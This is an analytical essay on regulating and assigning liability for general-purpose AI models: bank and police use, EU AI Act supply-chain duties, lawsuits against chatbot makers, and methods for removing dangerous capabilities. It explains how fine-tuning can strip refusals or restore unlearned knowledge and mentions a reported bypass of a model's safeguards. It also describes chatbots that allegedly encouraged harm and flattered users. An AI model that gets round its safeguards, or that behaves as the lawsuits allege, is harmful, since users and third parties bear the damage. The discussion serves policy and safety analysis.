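Bank supervisors have long expected banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, issued influential guidance on this in 2011. It defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Banks were expected to check whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what later happened.

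A credit scorer fits that guidance because it produces a number that can be checked against whether the borrower later repays. A general model fits it only for some uses. If a bank asks it for the probability that a borrower will default, the answer is a quantitative estimate. If the bank asks it to summarise a complaint or draft a letter, the output is text, which the 2011 definition does not obviously cover. A summary also has no later outcome to compare it with.

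Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks there, adopted a wider definition of a model in its 2023 model-risk principles. It includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a system that writes text can fall within it. A bank must then manage the system's risk, but the definition does not settle how to measure that risk. The 2011 guidance also expected banks to validate their own use of a supplier's product even when the supplier kept its workings secret, which is much easier for a model that produces a score than for an assistant with thousands of uses.

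EU law also distinguishes by whom the bank is assessing. Annex III covers evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. A bank could use a tool built to read companies' balance sheets without any high-risk duties, but using the same model in a tool that judges households from their bank statements would trigger all of them. The Commission's draft even excludes a tool that scores a sole trader using only business data. The model's abilities are the same in each case, so the bank has to control which customers' files its staff give it.

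### Policing

Police forces use AI for tasks such as matching faces and predicting reoffending, and they increasingly use general models to summarise evidence and draft reports. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that the usual safeguards were designed for the older, task-specific tools. They explain why each of four qualities recommended in guidance on police AI is harder to assure in a general model.

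- **Accuracy.** A face match is right or wrong, so testers can count the errors. Every sentence in a summary of a witness statement might be true while the summary misleads by leaving something out. Relins and Birks cite tests in which computer code that had passed automatic checks was often still unfit for use.
- **Bias.** Testers can compare a risk score's error rates across ethnic groups. In written text, bias may lie in describing one group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed". Finding it means reading closely, which is hard to do for thousands of documents.
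- **Explainability.** Researchers can vary the inputs to a scoring system and see which ones change the score. A language model can always supply a fluent explanation, but studies have found that such explanations often leave out what actually determined the answer.
- **Accountability.** A score is one input to an officer's decision, so it is clear where the officer's responsibility begins. A written analysis does the officer's own reasoning for them, in prose that is designed to be convincing.

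The last point also undermines the most common safeguard, having a person check the output. An officer can reliably find the mistakes in a summary of a long file only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces cannot save all of that work and still have meaningful oversight. They recommend using a narrow tool where one is feasible and pausing the operational use of general models in policing until researchers have evidence for each task. They also want an independent body with regulatory authority to oversee that use.

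Their argument is strongest for open-ended analysis, such as assessing the risk to a child from a bundle of reports. It is weaker for bounded jobs. If a police force uses a general model to extract dates and number plates from statements, it can mark up a few thousand statements by hand and count the model's errors, as the lender did with its old loans. The model's generality does not prevent that test, but the force has to repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model.

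Checking a sample also preserves more of the time saved than the paper allows. Suppose a force produces 10,000 summaries a year and officers check 500 of them against the full files. That takes about 5% of the time needed to check them all. If they find no serious errors, the true rate is probably below 0.6%, or at most about 60 summaries a year, but the force would not know which ones. That might be acceptable for archiving closed cases, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to arrest someone.

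Relins and Birks would classify any system built on a general model as general, even if the product has a narrow use. The EU classifies systems by their declared purpose. For the force's number-plate tool, the EU's approach seems better because testers can tell from the purpose what to measure. Relins and Birks's approach is better for finding out what else the tool might do if an officer types in a different request.

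### What use-based rules cost and what they miss

The main argument for regulating uses is that harm arises from how a system is used. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the employer used a specialised scorer or a general assistant, so both should meet the same standard. A declared use also gives testers something specific to test. Wang and colleagues argued that one rule can cover similar predictions in several fields.

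Much of the cost of complying with these rules is fixed. If compliance costs a hypothetical €300,000, a supplier with 30 recruitment clients has to recover €10,000 from each, while one with 3,000 clients needs only €100 from each. A small firm with one well-tested product could therefore find compliance harder than a large provider of general assistants. The large provider can also exclude the regulated use and keep selling its assistants for everything else. The exemptions reduce the cost for simple tools, but a firm has to classify its product correctly to use them.

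Sixteen arbitral institutions, which administer private settlements of legal disputes, also object that the duties could fall on the wrong party. In a July 2026 letter to the Commission, they argued that the draft risks obscuring who is accountable when arbitrators use AI, according to Mondaq. A rule based on use works only if it is clear whose use it is, which is harder to establish when one organisation supplies the tool and another makes the decision.

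Relabelling is a more serious weakness. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid language in their marketing and contracts that promotes high-risk uses, unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. This is ordinary legal advice, and following it can do some good, since fewer recruiters will buy an assistant for screening if nobody advertises it for that. But a company can change the wording quickly, and the assistant remains just as able to rank CVs. The draft guidelines make it hard for a provider to sustain a dishonest exclusion of high-risk uses, but they do much less when the exclusion is honest and customers ignore it.

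A use can also become riskier after the product is sold. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. The risk rises even though the product's label hasn't changed and the software works as its provider intended. A classification made before sale will miss such changes unless someone tracks how people use the results.

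Providers may be able to supply some of that information. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio already sort conversations by task, so a regulator could ask a provider that excludes hiring to estimate how often customers use its assistant for hiring anyway. One conversation in a million would mean the exclusion was working, but one in fifty would give the regulator good reason to treat hiring as part of what the product is for. Such an estimate would test the declared purpose against evidence, which the regulator cannot do by reading the provider's marketing. It would not be available for models that run on customers' own computers, and some business contracts may prevent the provider from analysing conversations.

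## Who is responsible when one model supplies many products

A model's declared purpose is harder to check when other firms retrain the model, build products on it and sell them to organisations that have never dealt with the original developer. If one of those products hurts somebody, the cause may lie in a step that most of the companies never saw.

### One harm along the chain

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general language model and lets other firms modify it. A second firm, the adapter, fine-tunes the model on health conversations so that it sounds calmer and raises fewer false alarms. A software firm builds a symptom-checking app on the adapted model, and a chain of clinics offers the app to its patients. A patient describes chest pain to the app, follows its advice to rest, and has a heart attack at home.

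*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after fine-tuning. Restoring the original activity in one layer brought the rate back up to 22.6%, so that layer seems to have carried much of the change. The lower rate is not necessarily worse, since the original model may have recommended urgent care too often. Judging this requires knowing which cases were urgent.

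| Party | What it knew | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the original model | Pretraining, safety training, terms of use, and access if it hosts the model |
| Adapter | Its own health conversations and any tests it ran | The fine-tuning data, the amount of training, and whether to release the result |
| App builder | Who would use the app and for what | The choice of model, the instructions, and fixed warnings for symptoms such as chest pain |
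| Clinics | Their patients, but little about the model | Whether to offer the app, and whether a nurse checks its advice |
| Patient | The symptoms | Whether to follow the advice |

The adapter could most easily have caught the problem, because it had the model before and after the change. If it had asked both versions the same 200 questions, a fall from 29% to 11% would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The app builder could have tested the finished product on urgent cases, and a rule that always sends people with chest pain to a doctor would have worked whatever the model did. The developer could not have found this particular fault before release, because it did not exist yet.

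### What the developer owes the firms that build on its model

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. The first covers training, testing and evaluation results, and goes to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The second goes to firms that want to build the model into their own systems, and must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for those firms to meet their own legal duties. Because the Act expressly puts evaluation results in the first set, a firm building a medical app may have to negotiate for the details of a test that matters to its patients.

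In the clinic case, these documents describe the original model. The adapter owes the app builder similar documents only if the law treats the adapter as a model provider, which it usually doesn't. The builder could therefore have excellent documentation for the original model but none for the adapted version its app uses. Article 25 of the Act narrows this gap for high-risk products by requiring the product's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

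A developer outside the EU can also pass on its duties. According to the European Commission, if a firm builds a foreign model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the developer counts as the model's provider there. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the firm becomes the provider and takes on those duties, even though it has probably never seen the model's training data.

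### When a customer becomes a provider

Article 25 also makes a company further down the chain responsible for the provider's duties for a high-risk system if the company puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A change of purpose is especially likely with general systems.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that turns a general assistant into a tool for sifting CVs becomes a provider because it has given the assistant a new purpose, even if it has changed nothing inside it. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes this paper.

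A clinic that set up a general assistant to tell patients whether they needed urgent care could take on a provider's duties in the same way, though few clinics have the staff to meet them. The original provider would have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion can also keep a product out of the high-risk category.

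It is often hard to say when a purpose has changed. CERRE describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills. If this triggered the rule, many ordinary customers would become providers of high-risk systems. Otherwise, staff could do most of the screening with the assistant while officially ranking by hand. Agents make this harder, because an agent with access to a company's files might start contributing to hiring decisions even though no one deployed it for that. CERRE thinks the rule does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

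The rule on substantial modification works better because it compares a product with an earlier assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the product's purpose. Providers can therefore avoid later work by describing future changes in advance. An agent that keeps updating its own weights from what it encounters in use is a difficult case because, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, the original evaluation did not cover the resulting changes.

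Even a planned change can cause harm elsewhere. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses systems from different suppliers. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first supplier recalibrates its system as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems now receive scores that differ from those used to validate them, so they may perform worse although nobody has changed them. No supplier has made a substantial modification, and each could truthfully say that its product had passed its assessment.

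### The one-third rule for modified models

Article 25 covers AI systems, and the Act does not specify when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the firm becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

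The Commission chose a ratio so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. The approximation used earlier for language models, 6 × weights × tokens, shows why this works. The number of weights is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

modification compute / original compute ≈ tokens used in the modification / tokens used in the original training

The rule therefore asks, roughly, whether the modifier trained the model on a third as much text as the developer did. (Reinforcement learning complicates this, because the model also spends computing on writing its own answers.)

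Suppose the developer in the clinic case used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the line at 10^25. Suppose also that the model has a trillion weights, and that the adapter trained all of them once on 6,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. The fine-tuning then took about

6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP

This is less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. The adapter would need about 1.7 trillion tokens to reach it, yet Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with only 6,000 examples.

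If a firm does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the firm uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Oddly, a firm that modified the model in the example with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would probably become its provider if it didn't know the original figure, but not if it did.

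Anyone who modifies a model enough to become its new provider normally only has to document their own changes and the data they used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

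The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. It could also treat some fine-tuning as the developer's own. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, the developer usually keeps control over the weights, which may be an important factor in deciding who made the change.

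### Judging a modification by what it changes

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to the modification's effect. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change in the model's behaviour instead. The Joint Research Centre published their study as outside advice in October 2025, three months after the Commission issued its guidelines.

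Their preferred method reuses Burden and colleagues' test of four abilities. Evaluators score the model before and after the modification, then add up the sizes of the differences to get a distance. Suppose the original scores 4.2, 4.0, 3.9 and 4.1, and the adapted model scores 4.2, 4.1, 3.7 and 4.0. The distance is 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.4. If several changes all push in the same direction, their distances add up, so a firm can't hide a large change by splitting it into small steps.

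They also describe a method that compares the two models' answers question by question. It corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models would reach simply by both being right often:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, they would agree on about 65% of the questions by chance. If they agree on 90%, their agreement score is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

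Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores because breadth defines a general-purpose model, and because answer-by-answer results depend heavily on the choice of questions. But the ability scores would probably miss the fault in the clinic app, because a model can become less inclined to recommend urgent care while its reasoning and comprehension stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change in this way, but leave measuring them to future work. Comparing answers would be much more likely to catch the fault, provided that someone had thought to include urgent medical cases among the questions.

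Neither method comes with a threshold, as Pacchiardi and colleagues regard setting one as a policy decision. Testing every modified model would also burden small firms. The researchers suggest experiments to find out whether cheaper measures, such as the amount of training data, predict the change in behaviour for common kinds of modification. A single figure for all kinds of modification is unlikely to work, partly because removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one.

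### Foreseeable harm and component parts

Regulation assigns duties before anything goes wrong, while liability law decides afterwards who pays. In the United States, injured people usually rely on negligence, product liability or both. A company is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. Strict product liability applies even if the company was careful, but the product must have been defective. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* bring both kinds of claim. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, part of their argument is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

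Courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every detail of it. A developer could hardly call health advice an unforeseeable use. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The developer in the clinic case could still argue that it had no way to foresee what one adapter's conversations would do to the model.

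American courts also protect suppliers of parts. Under the component-parts doctrine, the supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in building it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the maker of the finished product is responsible. In the 1990s DuPont relied on this rule when patients sued over jaw implants that contained its Teflon. Teflon was safe in its many ordinary uses, and the courts did not expect DuPont to become an expert in implants.

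A general model resembles Teflon in having countless uses, but an implant maker doesn't turn Teflon into a different material. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so nobody can separate the developer's part of the finished product from the adapter's. The original model might be safe and every sentence in the adapter's data accurate, yet the combination could give dangerous advice. (Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes separately, which at least makes it easy to compare the two versions.)

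Developers also tend to stay involved after a sale. A plastic supplier has little to do with its product once it ships, while a developer that sells access through an API runs the model for every query, updates it and can cut off a customer. A court might regard this as substantial participation in the finished product. That would be harder to argue for a developer that published the weights and had no further contact with their users.

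### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If a company fails to produce evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

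The directive also makes the maker of a defective component liable, alongside the maker of the finished product. A component can be intangible, so a model should qualify. The component's maker can avoid liability by showing that the fault came from the design of the product around it. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer, but it is not liable for faults in parts that its changes did not affect. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves.

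In the clinic case, the patient could therefore sue the app builder without first working out which company caused the fault. The adapter could not use the one-third rule as a defence, because the Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. It could be a manufacturer under the directive even if its fine-tuning were hundreds of thousands of times too small to make it a model provider under the AI Act.

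The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It would not help an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, who would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national negligence rules.

### Suits against chatbot makers

Garcia v. Character Technologies, the best-known American case, also came closest to testing liability along a supply chain. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot, Character.AI, died by suicide. According to Fortune (2026), lawyers for the families in this and similar cases argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google. Google later rehired them and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. The Los Angeles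 Times (2026) reports that Google has denied ever having "had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's model.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design features. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. These rulings decided only whether Garcia had a case to argue, so they did not establish that anyone was liable. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

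No court has decided liability in *Raine v. OpenAI*, as far as public sources show. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 over the death of their teenage son. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, quoted by ThePrint, called it amazing to blame him for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others in San Francisco and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it.

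The suits that prompted the order target particular design choices, including a memory that stores personal details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with users. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits in October, and Realtid's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US states sued the company the same month. A federal case over a murder-suicide is going ahead after a judge ruled in April that the state proceedings did not displace it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

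Other suits concern harm to third parties. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a later filing it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It repeated its request for dismissal in November, after the plaintiffs amended their claims.

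The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raise the issue of foreseeability in a different way. Seven families allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to alert the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed further complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). A company can plausibly deny foreseeing what one user among hundreds of millions will do, but much less plausibly if its own monitoring had flagged that user.

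In all the cases about ChatGPT, OpenAI developed the model, built the product and ran the service. Those cases may establish whether a chatbot is a product and how much its maker must foresee, but they will do little to clarify how to divide responsibility among separate companies. Because Garcia was settled, that part of the law remains largely untested.

### Who could have prevented the harm

Upstream developers argue that they cannot foresee every use of their models, and the evidence on fine-tuning gives them considerable support. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that would let a developer calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change its model, and they doubted that one would appear soon. If developers had to pay for every harm that other firms' changes caused, they might stop allowing fine-tuning or refuse to publish weights. Small firms that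 build careful products on other companies' models would lose the most.

Their critics reply that the developer alone controls the original model, and that some safeguards work only there. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her to stop her medication, make a similar argument against OpenAI. They point to the company's public rules for its models, which firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but let users override the guidance on regulated medical advice. They say OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that she had used a model it has since withdrawn. The allegations are unproven, and a firm limit on medical advice would also deprive many people of useful answers.

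Scale strengthens the critics' case. Suppose 500 firms each build a product on one model, each product handles 100,000 conversations a year, and a flaw in the model causes one serious harm per million conversations. That makes about 50 harms a year in total, but each firm would see one only about every ten years and would probably put it down to bad luck. A developer that serves all 500 through its API could see the pattern and correct the flaw once for everyone. If it had published the weights instead, it would see no more than the firms do.

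The reverse is true of the clinic case, where one adapter introduced the fault and could have found it with a few hundred questions, while the developer had no reason to look. So it makes sense to hold developers responsible for faults that their model carries into every product, and adapters responsible for faults they add. Telling the two apart requires running the same questions through the original and the modified model, so someone must have kept both. The AI Act's rules for models don't require an adapter below the one-third line to keep either version, or even a record of what it changed.

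## Removing or restricting particular abilities of a general model

A developer worried about one ability of its model can try to remove that ability, or keep people from using it, before other firms build on the model. The developer can act at six points in the model's life. Earlier measures tend to last longer, but mistakes in them are harder to correct.

| Point | What the developer does | What happens if people can download the weights |
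|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Leaves material out of the training data | The gap largely remains |
| After pretraining | Trains the model to lose particular knowledge | Modest retraining can bring it back |
| Safety training | Trains the model to decline some requests | Modest retraining can undo it |
| Running the model | Screens requests and answers with other software | Users can leave the screen out |
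| Building the product | Restricts its topics and tools | Users can build their own product |
| Selling it | Chooses who gets access | Everybody has access |

### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model continues to lack knowledge of a subject left out of its training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and others on the same collection without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

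Reading every document closely would take too much computing, so the filter works in two stages. A program first keeps every document that contains fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen", which is about 92% of the collection. A small classifier can then read the rest and keep the harmless ones, using an estimated 0.83% of the computing that training takes. The main pretraining data went through only the first stage, so everything the word list caught was dropped.

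The filtered models knew little about the biology removed from their training data, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, within a few hundred steps.

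Those 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training data, so the experiment shows only that a small amount of further training doesn't restore the knowledge. Someone with far more text and computing could presumably teach the model the subject. The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped at the point where the unfiltered model scored 50% on a four-option test of the biology, where guessing would score 25%.

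Filtering training data removes knowledge from a model, but in tests the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool would do. A second safeguard helped prevent this, but nothing tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied information.

The claim that filtering does not harm a model's other abilities also needs qualification. The test uses harmless questions about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and hostile applications. Filtering is meant to lower the score, but a model that scores low is also less useful to vaccine researchers with similar questions.

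*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, names the amount of computation required as the main drawback of this approach. That claim and the figure of 0.83% can both be right, because the filter takes little computation if the developer runs it before training, but a developer that discovers a gap in the filter afterwards has to train the model again.

Filtering whole documents is also coarse, since an article on farming may contain one paragraph about a dangerous pathogen. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. It notes that early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, and scattered fragments are one likely reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a harder version of the problem as unsolved, in which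 a model might infer something dangerous from data that are all harmless. It is also not known how much removing knowledge of one field weakens a model's abilities in others.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI filtered the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit the model's hacking skills. The model is in the 3-trillion-weight class, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the developers had found hacking material in the reinforcement learning tasks and in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. They removed it from both and kept general programming.

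Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.5 points over the previous model, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

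How much that sixth matters depends on which tasks the model lost. If every task became a little less likely to succeed, an attacker could make up the difference by trying again, because at least one of two independent attempts at 81% succeeds about 96% of the time. If the model can no longer do certain tasks at all, retrying won't help, and the filter has removed an ability. The same average score could result from either case.

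The filter does not seem to have reduced general ability much. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot had good reason to work on the training data instead of relying on refusals. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. At that time, the model's limited skill offered more protection than its safeguards. It scored 32% on a public test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

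Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, like the European one for systemic risk, so as the best closed models improve, Moonshot could publish more dangerous weights without breaking its own rule.

### Why attack and defence share skills

The results for biology and hacking differ partly because hacking draws heavily on programming, which the developer wants to keep. Much of the biology in O'Brien and colleagues' test is knowledge from a recognisable literature, which a filter can find. But a model that can read a large program, work out what it does and spot its errors has most of what it needs to find a security flaw, so deleting the texts on hacking leaves much of the skill in place.

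The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. The comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and O'Brien and colleagues' models is rough, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has over 400 times as many weights and the tests have little in common.

Defenders also need these skills. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and usually checks the repair by writing a small test that triggers the flaw. That test is already part of a demonstration of how to attack the unrepaired program. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models improve security because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. The 9.5 points Moonshot removed were therefore a loss to those organisations too.

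The difference between attack and defence often lies in who owns the software and what the person intends to do, and neither is visible in the code. Restricting later steps, such as chaining several flaws into a working attack, harms defenders less than restricting the search for flaws. But it still affects some defenders, because companies hire people to attack their systems in order to test them.

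### Removing knowledge afterwards and training a model to decline

A developer can try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model by training it further, which is called unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity on harmful examples and preserve it on harmless ones. In the comparison by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as filtering the training data did, until someone fine-tuned the model again.

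One explanation is that later training puts a thin layer over an ability that is still there. A little retraining on a related task can remove this layer, which earlier researchers quoted by O'Brien and colleagues call a "wrapper". *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concludes from such work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a pretraining method that concentrates the knowledge a developer may want to remove in a chosen part of the network, which the developer can then delete. One training run could in principle produce both a full version for vetted laboratories and a reduced one for everyone else. So far the evidence comes from models with 64 million and 254 million weights. The researchers removed Spanish or biology knowledge from Wikipedia as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and measured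 prediction loss instead of performance on real tasks.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for certain knowledge without removing that knowledge. Developers use it widely because it is easy to add and they can adjust it without retraining the model from scratch. However, it may not carry over to new languages or agent work, and later training can weaken it. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. A model trained to be cautious also declines some harmless requests.

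### Screening requests and answers

Screening leaves the model unchanged and puts a classifier, usually a smaller AI system, between it and the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this method for Claude Fable 5, a general model released in June 2026. The classifier for cyberattacks blocks clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find security flaws. It also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only something harmless.

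Widening a filter's margin can block many more harmless requests. In a hypothetical example, customers send a million programming requests, of which 100 are harmful. One setting catches 95 of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. A stricter setting catches 99 and blocks 5%, or about 50,000. The stricter setting therefore blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches.

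Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating. To reduce the frustration, it passes blocked requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. The approach also reduces customers' privacy, because Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data to study attempts to get round its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

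Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses. It distinguishes narrow bypasses, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. No one had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by the end of June 2026. The main advantage of screening is that a developer can repair it quickly, since training a new classifier takes days or weeks and doesn't require changing the model. But screening works only while the developer runs the model.

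### Limiting the product and its users

A firm can also narrow the product it builds on a model. It can give the product few tools or fixed instructions, or let it choose only from a short list, as Utah's pilot does for acne prescriptions. This takes nothing away from the model's other users, and it usually makes the product easier to test. But the abilities stay in the model. When the British and American testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models, those models outperformed Kimi K3 by a wide margin on the attack tasks.

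The last option is to give different people different versions of a model. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with guardrails for subjects including cybersecurity and biology, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* reported at the launch. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

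Staged access is the only one of these measures that keeps the full ability available to people who can use it for defence. It disadvantages everyone outside the chosen group, such as a small company that has software to protect but no relationship with the developer. It also depends on the partners being chosen well and keeping their access secure.

### How two models disappeared for 19 days

The US government adopted staged access as policy on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, printed in the Federal Register. The order required the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing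 them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. The government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

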